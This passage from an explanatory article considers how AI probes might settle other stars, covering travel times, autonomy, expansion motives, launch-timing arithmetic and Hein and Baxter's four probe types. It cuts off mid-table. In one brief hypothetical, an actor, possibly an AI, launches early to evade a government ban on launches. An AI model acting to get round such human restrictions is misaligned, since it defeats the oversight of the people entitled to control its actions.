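# How artificial intelligences might settle the galaxy: expeditions, outposts and the minds sent to found them

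## What machine settlement of the galaxy means and where the idea came from

Machine settlement of the galaxy is a set of scenarios in which artificial intelligences travel to other stars, build lasting installations using local rock, ice and starlight, and send more craft onward. The subject draws on astronomy, rocketry, computer science and the search for extraterrestrial life. Nobody has tried it. Astronomers have measured the distances, and travel times can be calculated from distance and speed, but most other claims rest on engineering studies, simulations, argument, the record of present-day machines, and the fact that no one has yet seen an alien outpost.

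An expedition consists of one or more craft sent to another star for a set purpose, carrying chosen minds and machines. One might go like this, with illustrative numbers. In year 0 a craft leaves the Sun for a star 10 light-years away, cruising at a tenth of the speed of light. It carries a computer that runs one or more AIs, a library of designs, some robots, and a compact set of mining and manufacturing equipment called the seed. For a century the AIs mostly maintain the craft, correcting its course, dealing with failed parts and fixing memory errors. In year 100 the craft brakes into orbit around the star. The AIs map the planets and asteroids and pick a small body with metals, ice and steady light, and the robots set the seed down on it.

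The robots put up solar panels, then smelt ore, then make parts for more diggers and furnaces, using computer chips from home until they can make their own. By year 150 the site has become an outpost, meaning a lasting installation that can think, repair itself and make things from local material. In year 200 it launches a craft towards a star 8 light-years farther out. That craft's robots land a second seed in year 280 and begin a second outpost, at a site nobody at home picked. If the new star lies directly beyond the first, the news reaches the Sun in year 298.

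A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a craft that can build copies of itself from material it finds. The expedition above fits this definition only loosely, because the copying takes a whole outpost and fifty years of industrial growth.

### Distances and delays

A light-year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Nothing known to physics, including spacecraft and signals, travels faster than light. The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is a little over four light-years away. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) makes order-of-magnitude estimates for machine expansion and counts roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. The disc of the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old.

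| Distance | At 1% of light speed | At 10% of light speed | By radio or laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 1,000 years | 100 years | 10 years |
| 100 light-years | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 100,000 light-years (the galaxy's disc) | 10 million years | 1 million years | 100,000 years |

These times are for unbroken flight, and every stop to build something adds to them. Even so, the slowest crossing in the table takes about a thousandth of the galaxy's age, which is why people ask why no one has seen an alien civilisation or its machines (the Fermi question).

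The last column matters most to anyone running an expedition. Suppose a craft reaches a star 10 light-years away in year 100, and its only furnace fails that week. A message describing the fault reaches home in year 110. If engineers there reply the same day, their advice arrives in year 120. Five rounds of question and answer take a century, and every engineer taking part was born after the launch. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the signal time to a rover on Mars as about twenty minutes. The delay to the star is about 260,000 times longer.

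### Why the distances call for autonomy, and why they favour machines

Present-day spacecraft rely on help from Earth. Hein and Baxter (2018) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* that a probe can enter a "safe" mode after a navigation failure and a Mars rover will stop before an unexpected obstacle. When they meet something truly new, both wait for mission control. A craft that did this 10 light-years away would sit idle for twenty years each time. It would also meet new situations at the worst moments. Hein and Baxter give the example of arrival at Alpha Centauri, where the craft would approach a double star from outside its plane, perform a complex series of manoeuvres to enter orbit, and then release smaller probes and coordinate their reports.

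This argument is about as secure as any in the field because it depends only on the speed of light. It is harder to say how much autonomy an expedition needs. A fixed survey of a system that telescopes have already mapped requires far less autonomy than building an industry from unfamiliar rock. Hein and Baxter sort probes into four types partly by how much autonomy they need.

There are separate reasons for preferring machines to living crews. At a tenth of light speed, a trip of 10 light-years takes a century, so a crew would have to raise its own replacements on the way. Ivliev lists what the ship must then carry: life support, medicine, heavy shielding, and a society able to reproduce and govern itself. For a sense of scale, Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) cites the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth's figure that a person in an industrialised country typically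 draws on 3 to 10 hectares of land, while the International Space Station has about the internal volume of a Boeing 747. A machine can go dormant for centuries, and its makers can launch many and expect to lose most of them.

Machines can also be light, within limits. Ivliev's nominal seed weighs 10 kilograms. At one per cent of light speed, its kinetic energy is about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. But Hein and Baxter expect a computer with the processing power of a human brain to weigh dozens to hundreds of tons, even with the technology of 2050 to 2060. A 100-ton payload at the same speed has ten thousand times the energy of Ivliev's seed. The low-energy version of the scenario therefore requires either a mind that needs much less processing power than a human brain or much better computers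 than Hein and Baxter expect.

Wordsworth resists the conclusion that space belongs to machines. He notes that no machine in space has yet grown, as living things do all the time on Earth, and he would rather see the whole biosphere extend outward. Centauri Dreams accepts the point about growth, calling a von Neumann probe "far beyond our capabilities", but still expects machine minds to make the first crossings. Sending machines avoids the problem of life support but requires a factory that can grow from a seed, and no one has solved either problem. Sending machines also doesn't have to exclude people permanently. A seedship, for instance, would carry embryos or genetic data along with machines to raise the first generation.

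### Kinds of mind, and the energy to run them

Writers on the subject use a few terms for the minds that might settle the galaxy. Artificial general intelligence, as Hein and Baxter define it, can perform a broad range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all cognitive tasks. An upload is a working software copy of a particular human brain, and nobody has made one.

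A mind that consists of software could be transmitted between stars, which a living traveller could not. Hein and Baxter describe a "traveling AI" that moves this way at the speed of light and runs on computers already waiting at the other end. For a star 10 light-years away, this cuts the journey from a century by spacecraft to ten years. A spacecraft must first make the slow trip and build the receiver.

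A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a large number of collectors around a star that capture much of its light. Discussions of these swarms often use the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, on which a Type II civilisation uses the energy of an entire star. Both ideas matter for settlement because a mature outpost powers its computing, manufacturing and launches with its star's light.

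### From automata to AI probes

The wish to spread life and mind among the stars is older than the computer. Ivliev traces it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer, who regarded it as a duty. The machine version grew out of lectures in the late 1940s in which John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, asked whether an automaton could make another as complicated as itself. He found that it could if it both followed a description of itself and copied that description into its offspring. Von Neumann was working on the logic of automata and had no spacecraft in mind. Others later named the self-replicating probe after him.

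Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer, contributed the idea of an intelligent interstellar probe in 1960. He proposed that a civilisation looking for others should send out automated probes instead of beaming radio signals for ages at stars where nobody might be listening. Each probe would carry its makers' knowledge and be able to hold a conversation on arrival, but it would not need to reproduce itself.

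Two papers published in 1980 combined these ideas. In one, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation would need to pay for only one self-replicating probe, because its descendants, built from local material, would explore the rest of the galaxy. He also argued that if anyone had ever done this, the probes would be here, and that since they are not, no other intelligent beings exist. Carl Sagan and William Newman objected that unchecked replicators could overrun the galaxy, so a prudent civilisation might well refuse to build them. In the other paper, Robert Freitas worked on the engineering, starting from Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed fusion-powered starship. He gave it a payload that would set up enough industry at the target star to build another Daedalus. Hein and Baxter remark that Freitas gave no details of the AI this would require.

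In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and described how a person's mind might move into a computer. Earlier writers had mostly treated probes as equipment, but on Moravec's view a galaxy full of machines could count as a human future.

For a long time, the mind was the vaguest part of every design. Andreas Hein addressed it in 2016 with plans for AI probes that would travel ahead of human settlers and build habitats for them. In a 2018 paper, he and the novelist Stephen Baxter examined what sort of intelligence each kind of mission requires. Ivliev argued in 2026 that the decisive step comes when a civilisation can keep a self-extending industrial and computing system running beyond its home planet with little biological help. He thinks partial replication would be enough, with local repair,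 spare modules and an occasional new probe from a mature site.

### What has flown and what companies have announced

Barrett (2026), in *Could AI data centers run in space?*, reported on 1 October 2026 that Google had just sent some of its AI chips into orbit as a small-scale test of whether data centres could one day run there.

The largest plan is SpaceX's. In January 2026 the company asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre. The FCC's public notice (2026) quotes SpaceX calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The commission approved the plan, by then named Starmind, on 25 November. According to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), this was the first US authorisation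 for a network designed to process data in orbit, and the licence requires all million satellites to be deployed by 2040. Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) reports that the satellites will be 70 to 75 metres across and fly at altitudes of 500 to about 1,000 kilometres.

None of them has flown. Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026) reports that Elon Musk expects the first to fly in the last quarter of 2027, with a larger deployment in 2028. The chipmaker Nvidia unveiled its computing platform for them only at the start of December 2026.

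The power involved is tiny by the standard of the Kardashev comparison. Ivliev puts the average computing load of SpaceX's first-generation design at about 120 kilowatts, so a million such satellites would draw 120 gigawatts. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some three million billion times as much. A later stage of the company's roadmap is closer to settlement. It includes factories on the Moon that would make solar panels and radiators from local material, and an electromagnetic launcher that would throw finished satellites into deep space. Ivliev sees these plans as evidence that the ingredients of machine expansion are attracting substantial investment, but classes them as "publicly stated commercial ambitions, not validated engineering outcomes".

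In June 2026 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, publicly asked Musk whether SpaceX should build a von Neumann probe. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). Optimi are Optimus robots, humanoid machines made by his car company, Tesla. He did not mention the mines, refineries and chip plants needed to make the next robot. Fraga's *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (2026) reports that by October Musk had conceded that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, might be right about exploring the galaxy with such probes by 2100. Light that leaves the Sun in 2026 will have travelled 74 light-years by then, so at most the probes could be exploring the Sun's own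 neighbourhood.

### How far spacecraft run themselves

On 11 October 2026 NASA's Perseverance rover passed 45.16 kilometres on Mars, the longest distance any vehicle had driven on another world. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) credits much of this to AutoNav, software on the rover that photographs the ground as it drives, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and steers between waypoints. Perseverance has covered more than 90 per cent of its distance this way, compared with about 5 per cent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

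The rover also manages part of its own schedule. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that, since 5 October 2023, an onboard planner has adjusted the schedule to Martian conditions and to how long each task actually takes. Previously, the rover followed times that a team on Earth had fixed in advance. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10 per cent.

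A more widely publicised demonstration used a more general AI but gave it less independence. For the Perseverance rover's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude studied orbital images and slope data, identified boulder fields and sand ripples, and wrote the waypoints, which people still choose on ordinary drives. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Claude did this work on Earth, and NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Relying on people on Earth to choose waypoints works with a communication delay of twenty minutes but would be useless with a delay of ten years.

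## Deciding whether to expand and when to launch

Even a machine that could run itself for a century at another star would need a reason to go, as would the people or AIs paying for the trip. Writers mostly give four reasons: resources, survival, knowledge and the value of future lives. The evidence consists only of arguments and calculations, since nobody has yet faced the choice.

### Reasons to go

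The most general argument for expanding is that it brings in resources. An agent can achieve more of its goal with more matter and energy. Other stars hold far more of both than the solar system does, and reaching them takes fewer resources than it yields. An agent with almost any goal therefore has a reason to expand. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to want the same means. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) applies the idea to whole civilisations. One that values happiness can support more happy minds with more resources, and one that values knowledge can do more research and store more results. Even a civilisation that values actions for their own sake needs resources to process the information required to act.

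They claim this for nearly all goals, but there are exceptions. An AI whose only task is to keep one garden in good order gains little from a second star. Expansion also helps only with goals that events ten light-years away can serve, because sending cargo between stars takes so much energy that an outpost will mostly use what it gathers on the spot. Sandberg and colleagues note that if value depends on the parts of a civilisation staying in touch, settling very distant galaxies loses much of its appeal, because the expansion of the universe eventually cuts them off from one another.

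The survival argument has fewer premises. A disaster could destroy everything in one star system, but an independent outpost elsewhere would survive, so a second home lowers the chance of losing everything. Ivliev adds that probes would use so little of an advanced civilisation's resources that even a small risk of disaster would justify sending them. The weak premise is that the outpost is independent. An asteroid that hits Earth wouldn't harm an outpost at another star, but a flaw in the AI that runs Earth might also harm the outpost if it runs a copy of the same AI.

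Curiosity justifies less than either. A probe could find out what lives under a distant planet's ice, which no telescope can do. But a survey craft can send home its findings and then stop operating, so curiosity about nearby stars gives nobody a reason to build lasting industry there, except as a base for looking farther out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the moral case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumed that a good life counts equally wherever and whenever someone lives it, that more good lives are better than fewer, and that other stars could power them. If so, unused starlight is a loss. Bostrom allowed ten billion people for an average star and ten trillion stars in the local supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes our own, which makes 10²³ people alive at once. Anyone who thinks morality is about helping people, not creating extra ones, will reject the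 second premise. The argument also requires settlement to produce lives worth living, so a star system full of unconscious factories would add nothing to Bostrom's total, though it might satisfy the agent in the resource argument.

### Reasons to stay at home

Sergey Popov, a Russian astrophysicist, argued in May 2026 that AI might talk civilisations out of expanding. In Ivliev's account of the argument, civilisations become too complex for their members to manage and hand more of their largest decisions to AI. If the wish to fill a galaxy comes mainly from prestige and romance, a rational adviser will recommend against expanding.

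Rationality is about how well an agent pursues its goals, and it doesn't determine what those goals should be. Ivliev agrees that an AI might cancel a crewed voyage undertaken for glory. The same AI might recommend probes to a civilisation that wanted above all to preserve its knowledge.

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (2024) that the urge to expand comes from biology, because natural selection favours the fittest. Machine minds, they argue, will develop without natural selection, so they need not be aggressive or expansionist and might spend a billion years leading "quiet, contemplative lives". This is a good objection to the assumption that machines will inherit human ambition. It has less force against the resource argument, which applies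 to any machine with a goal that more matter would serve.

The Earth scientist Craig Walton disputes the premise about selection. Evolution requires variation, inheritance and a non-random difference in which variants survive, and Walton argues in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that self-copying machines at different stars would have all three. They would have to adapt to local materials, and the speed of light would stop them from keeping their software identical. Designs that copied themselves more would become more common. Walton accepts that an AI determined to avoid evolution could do so by never expanding, so the objection doesn't apply to a contented machine that stays at home. But a civilisation that hopes to expand a little and then stop has a problem, because the lineages that keep expanding will come to outnumber the ones that stop.

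Advanced minds might also turn inward rather than expand. In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, which holds that civilisations move towards ever smaller, denser and more efficient computing until they end up in something like a black hole. Its best support is signal delay. A signal crosses a computer ten metres wide in about 33 billionths of a second, while a reply from a star 10 light-years away takes 20 years. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would experience that wait as 20 million years.

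A mind like that would have good reason to keep most of its thinking in one place, but it would still need energy, and a single accident could destroy it. Smart's hypothesis is a more convincing account of where a civilisation would do most of its computing than of why it would send nothing out.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent civilisation, so that fast expanders collapse or switch to slower growth. Some arithmetic supports them. An economy that grows 1 per cent a year becomes about 21,000 times larger in a thousand years. In that time, settlers moving outward at a tenth of light speed would reach 100 light-years. In the next thousand years the economy would have to grow another 21,000-fold, but the settled volume could grow only eightfold. A civilisation therefore cannot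 keep up its growth rate by expanding, though it can still gain from expanding slowly if it only wants a larger economy.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

A civilisation might also claim resources early but wait to use them. The idea rests on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the number of bits each joule can erase. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by computing reversibly, but they must still erase bits to correct errors.

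In the long run, the natural place to dump heat is the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the Big Bang, now about three degrees above absolute zero. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will cool for another 1.4 trillion years and then level off at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could do roughly 10³⁰ times as much of this kind of computing with it as it could today. They call this strategy aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. A mind made of software could pause for the whole period without experiencing the wait. The civilisation would need very good internal coordination, since any member in a hurry could start using the stored energy early.

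In the hypothesis, the aestivators expand to secure raw materials before going dormant, so none of this is a reason not to expand.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the physics doesn't favour waiting either. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of the computer and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume that this entropy must go into the background radiation, but the universe today has plenty of other places for it. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and push the entropy into the cold object until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the pair was from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the background radiation, so there is no gain from postponing the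 work.

On this analysis, waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used that matter until it is all at a single temperature. Until then, the cooling of the universe is another reason to expand. Even a cold, inert lump of matter is useful, because a civilisation can make it into a box, trap some background radiation inside, and run an engine between the box and something at another temperature.

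Bennett and colleagues make the stronger argument about thermodynamics, although they leave open whether the far-future gain would remain in a more realistic model of the cosmos. The dispute makes little difference to the decision to launch, because both papers support taking control of matter early for an agent that wants as much computation as possible.

### Whether one expanding actor is enough

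Ivliev argues that any reason for staying at home would have to persuade everybody. Advanced civilisations need not share values, and a single one that expanded could seed a large region over millions of years. *A social science perspective on the Fermi paradox* (2024) also casts doubt on motives, ranking explanations based on the particular goals of aliens as the least plausible of the social ones.

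The strength of this answer depends on how many actors there are. Suppose each has an independent 99 per cent chance of abstaining. The chance that all of them abstain is then about 90 per cent for ten actors and 0.004 per cent for a thousand. Nobody knows the true number. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, favours the view that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations, all of which lack either the technology or the desire for large-scale engineering in space.

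The calculation also assumes that the actors decide independently. If Popov is right that a rational comparison of costs and benefits doesn't favour expansion, capable AIs everywhere would tend to decide against it for the same reason, and a thousand of them would be little more likely than one to include an AI that expands. Others may also be able to stop an actor that wants to expand. Sandberg and colleagues, for instance, assume that an early civilisation could limit what newcomers inside its territory do. A government that controlled every launch site in the solar system could similarly restrict a company or an AI.

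Universal restraint is unlikely if many actors have different values and nobody can block a launch. It is quite possible if there are few actors, or if one of them is in charge. Where restraint looks unlikely, those who would rather stay at home can't keep the galaxy empty by abstaining, and in a race they may lose the stars they cared about.

### The wait calculation

An actor that has decided to go still has to choose a launch date. If spacecraft keep getting faster, a craft that leaves later may arrive first. Andrew Kennedy analysed this problem in *Interstellar Travel* (2006), using the example of a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. He showed that if progress is steady, one launch date gives the earliest arrival.

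Take an illustrative star 10 light-years away. Today's best craft travels at 1 per cent of light speed, and the speed doubles every 50 years. A craft that leaves in year t then arrives in year

t + 1,000 × 2^(−t/50)

where the first term is the wait and the second is the flight.

| Launch year | Speed (% of light speed) | Flight time (years) | Arrival year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
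| 50 | 2 | 500 | 550 |
| 100 | 4 | 250 | 350 |
| 150 | 8 | 125 | 275 |
| 190 | 14 | 72 | 262 |
| 250 | 32 | 31 | 281 |
| 300 | 64 | 16 | 316 |

Each year of waiting delays the launch by a year but shortens the flight by about 1.4 per cent. At the start, that takes 14 years off a 1,000-year flight, so waiting leads to an earlier arrival. By year 190 the flight takes 72 years, and another year of waiting would shorten it by only about a year. The expedition should launch then, because further delay would no longer bring the arrival forward.

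By the same reasoning, the best time to launch, whatever the distance, is when the flight would take 1.44 times the doubling period, or 72 years if that period is 50 years. The rule then fails for stars more than 72 light-years away, because a craft would have to travel faster than light to reach them in that time. For those stars, the best plan is to wait until speeds stop improving much.

If progress is slower and speed doubles every 100 years, the best launch is in year 279 and the craft arrives in year 424. If doubling takes more than 693 years, any wait delays arrival, so the craft should leave at once.

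A complete stall is worse, especially if nobody recognises it. Suppose speeds stop improving in year 100, at 4 per cent of light speed. A crew that sees this and leaves immediately arrives in year 350, while a crew that waits until year 190 for better engines arrives in year 440. Both still arrive more than five centuries before a craft that left in year 0. Waiting 190 years beats leaving in year 0 as long as speeds rise by about a quarter in that time, so waiting loses only if progress has almost stopped already.

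If a rival can build the same craft, year 190 is still the best time to launch. A craft that leaves in year 150 arrives 13 years later than one that leaves in 190. If the rival's craft are always twice as fast, it can leave in year 140 and arrive in year 212, and the slower side cannot get there first no matter when it launches. Launching before year 190 would only delay the slower side's arrival, so it would do better to choose another star. Leaving early makes sense if a rival might close the launch sites. A craft that leaves in year 149 to avoid a ban arrives in about year 276, only 14 years after the earliest possible arrival.

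The reasoning so far considers only arrival time, but the survival argument also depends on departure time. If a catastrophe at home has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, waiting until year 190 to launch carries a 17 per cent chance that no craft ever leaves. An actor worried about extinction might therefore launch a slow craft early as insurance and accept that a faster one will probably pass it. An actor motivated by curiosity has a reason to wait, because better telescopes will show which stars are worth the trip. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, for example, is meant to photograph potentially habitable planets directly.

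Nobody needs to choose a launch date yet. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from being able to run a self-extending industry in space, and calls the estimate heuristic.

### What a year of delay costs

Waiting wastes energy even without rivals or disasters. In one second the Sun gives out enough energy to accelerate roughly eight trillion of Ivliev's 10-kilogram seeds to 1 per cent of light speed, and nearly all of it goes unused. But the loss is a tiny share of the energy available, because the Sun will shine for billions more years.

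Delaying a launch also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The Milky Way is unaffected, since gravity holds it together. Beyond the neighbouring galaxies, however, is the event horizon, the greatest distance that light leaving now could ever cover, and galaxies keep passing beyond it. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, the distance of galaxies whose light has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength on the way here. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph by the Hubble Space Telescope, have already crossed it.

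In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that people could still affect a region about 16.5 billion light-years in radius, containing about 20 billion galaxies. Measured in today's distances, that radius shrinks by one light-year each year, so the region loses about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume, or three or four galaxies, every year.

Speed matters far more than the launch date, even though each year of delay loses several galaxies. The volume within reach grows roughly with the cube of a craft's speed, so a fleet at a tenth of light speed could reach only about a thousandth of the region Ord describes. Waiting 50 years to double the speed would multiply the reachable volume about eightfold, while the delay would shrink it by about one part in 110 million.

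By the same figures, delaying launch by a thousand years loses about one part in 5.5 million of the future's value, if that value is proportional to the matter within reach. The delay is worthwhile if a thousand years of study lowers the chance of ruining the whole project by more than that. There is plenty to study, including whether the AIs have the right goals and whether they have any experiences at all. Rees and Livio remark that a future of machines without an inner life would seem "rather bleak". In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom similarly estimated that cutting the risk of permanent ruin by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A pause would also give the parties time to agree on rules for their outposts.

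This reasoning assumes that civilisation survives the pause. If the annual chance of a catastrophe at home is even one in a million, the expected loss each year is over 5,000 times the loss from galaxies receding out of reach. The serious reasons to hurry are danger at home and competition.

An actor that fears a catastrophe at home but is unsure what its outposts should be for could send a few craft to nearby stars with orders only to survey the system, build a receiver and wait for instructions. It could then decide the outposts' purpose after launch, which matters because, as Sandberg and colleagues observe, a civilisation may be unable to renegotiate a settlement plan once it is under way. But a catastrophe could destroy the home civilisation before it sends instructions, so the actor has to decide before launch what the machines should do if none arrive.

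## Matching kinds of mind to expeditions

How well the machines cope without instructions depends on the minds aboard. Hein and Baxter distinguish four types of AI probe by the work each would do: the Explorer, the Philosopher, the Founder and the Ambassador. Nobody has built any of them, so the case for matching types to missions rests on argument and hypothetical examples. The AI of 2026 provides some evidence about which types are feasible.

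### The four types of probe

An Explorer carries out a survey that people planned before launch, in a system that telescopes have already studied. It corrects its course, makes spare parts from stored designs, handles faults and makes small decisions, such as which sub-probe uses the radio first. Hein and Baxter think its mind could be an extension of the image-recognition and scheduling software of 2018. The Explorer copes poorly with surprises, because its training data and fixed goals limit what it can do. An onboard workshop gives it more options, but these don't always help. In one of Hein and Baxter's examples, a probe builds a larger aperture for its telescope, which shifts the craft's centre of mass. The probe then burns more fuel and has a shorter life.

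A Philosopher plans its own science. It notices something odd, forms a hypothesis and works out a test, within limits its makers set, such as a rule against contaminating a living planet. Hein and Baxter give the example of AXIS, a probe in Greg Bear's novel *Queen of Angels* (1990). AXIS sees circular structures on a planet, supposes that aliens made them and later disproves the idea. A Philosopher could also send home a "world model", a simulation of the star system on which people could run experiments. Aerospace America's *Exploring Other Worlds Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a talk in which Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued that a search for life at Alpha Centauri would need this kind of independence.

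A Founder changes the place it reaches. It finds ore, then designs, builds and tests habitats, and it may alter a planet's climate. Large systems fail in ways nobody planned for, and a leaking habitat can kill people, so Hein and Baxter expect a Founder to need a broad range of abilities at or above the human level.

An Ambassador handles contact with aliens on humanity's behalf. It has to recognise a signal, translate it and compose a reply the aliens are likely to understand. It also needs political judgement. Bracewell, who proposed the first such probe, thought that a probe visiting a planet like Earth might avoid stirring up rivalries by speaking through a single worldwide body, and suggested NASA. Hein and Baxter want people to debate an Ambassador's rules in public before launch, including when it should hide the direction it came from.

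They list the tasks that each type must be able to do:

| Task | Explorer | Philosopher | Founder | Ambassador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise patterns in signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devise scientific hypotheses | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test hypotheses | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identify resources | – | – | Yes | – |
| Design things | – | – | Yes | – |
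| Process resources | – | – | Yes | – |
| Construct things | – | – | Yes | – |
| Verify and test what it has built | – | – | Yes | – |
| Translate any language | – | – | – | Yes |
| Hold a conversation | – | – | – | Yes |

The Founder and the Ambassador both have to do all of the Philosopher's tasks. Of the two, only the Founder needs to build things and only the Ambassador needs to talk to aliens. An expedition to build an outpost in a system that may be inhabited therefore needs both, or one mind with the abilities of both.

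The table doesn't entirely fit Hein and Baxter's own descriptions. They suggest that a Philosopher might make copies of itself from local material, which would require all the building tasks they list only for Founders. They also imagine Founders that raise children from a seedship, which would involve much conversation. It is safer to treat the four types as useful bundles of abilities than as fixed designs.

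### Measuring a mind against a mission

Hein and Baxter compare the types using a measure called pragmatic general intelligence. It descends from a definition by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who scored an agent by how well it would do in every environment that a computer could simulate. Simple environments count for more in their score. Each extra bit in the shortest program that generates an environment halves its weight. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, kept the weighted sum but let the weights reflect the places and goals that an agent is likely to face. In symbols:

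Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g, T)

π stands for the agent, μ for an environment, g for a goal and T for a stretch of time. V, the expected goal achievement, is a number from 0 to 1 for how fully the agent can expect to reach that goal in that environment and time. The weight ν depends on how likely the environment is, and γ on how much the goal matters there. The score Π is the sum of V × ν × γ over every combination of environment, goal and time. Both breadth and depth raise the score. If two goals carry equal weight, an agent that achieves 0.2 on each scores the same as one that achieves 0.4 on one and nothing on the other.

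Suppose, for illustration, that an Explorer achieves 0.8 in surroundings like those it trained on and 0 anywhere else. If 90 per cent of the weight is on familiar surroundings, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 90 per cent is on unfamiliar ones, it scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A Philosopher that achieves 0.8 in familiar surroundings and 0.6 in unfamiliar ones scores 0.78 with the first weighting and 0.62 with the second. Hein and Baxter express this as a limit, in which the Explorer's score falls towards zero as the target system's resemblance to the solar system does.

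The mathematics adds nothing to the starting assumption that an Explorer achieves almost nothing in an environment unlike its training data. That assumption is too pessimistic for some of an Explorer's work. Iron absorbs the same wavelengths of light at every star, and gravity follows the same law, so an Explorer could still map orbits and measure compositions in an unfamiliar system. It would be much worse at deciding whether a strange stain on a rock was alive.

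Hein and Baxter also rank the types with two inequalities. According to the first, the Philosopher does at least as well as the Explorer for every goal in every environment. They reach this result by assuming that the Philosopher is a Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Part of a Gödel machine acts on the world, while another part searches for a proof that some change to the machine's own program would increase its expected reward. The machine makes the change only if it finds a proof.

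This follows only if the machine starts with the Explorer's abilities, its beliefs about the world are correct, and the search for proofs doesn't use up time and power that the mission needs. Even then, an expected reward is an average over the environments the machine considers likely, so a change can raise the average and still make the machine worse in the environment where it has landed. The makers of the leading AI models of 2026 improve them by training and testing, without a proof that each change will help.

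The second inequality puts the Founder at or above the Philosopher, because a Founder has more goals and must meet stricter safety standards. But the harder job shows only that a Founder would need a better mind. Suppose a Founder scores 0.5 on science and 0.9 on building, while a Philosopher scores 0.8 and 0.1. If both goals count equally, the Founder averages 0.7 and the Philosopher 0.45, but on a purely scientific mission the Philosopher leads by 0.8 to 0.5. Hein and Baxter accept that a Philosopher might do better on individual goals such as forming hypotheses. Their inequality holds only if the Founder's lead on other goals makes up for this.

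Someone planning a real mission would also struggle to set the weights. Astronomers could estimate how likely each kind of terrain is in a system that telescopes have mapped in detail, but they would have to guess for a system they know little about, which is where the choice of mind matters most.

### Sending three minds to three stars

A planner can work with rough chances of success instead. Imagine three targets: A, which telescopes have surveyed well; B, which is little known; and C, which may be the source of an artificial signal. The planner has one Explorer, one Philosopher and one Ambassador, with these invented chances of success:

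| | A: well surveyed | B: little known | C: possible signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Philosopher | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ambassador | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

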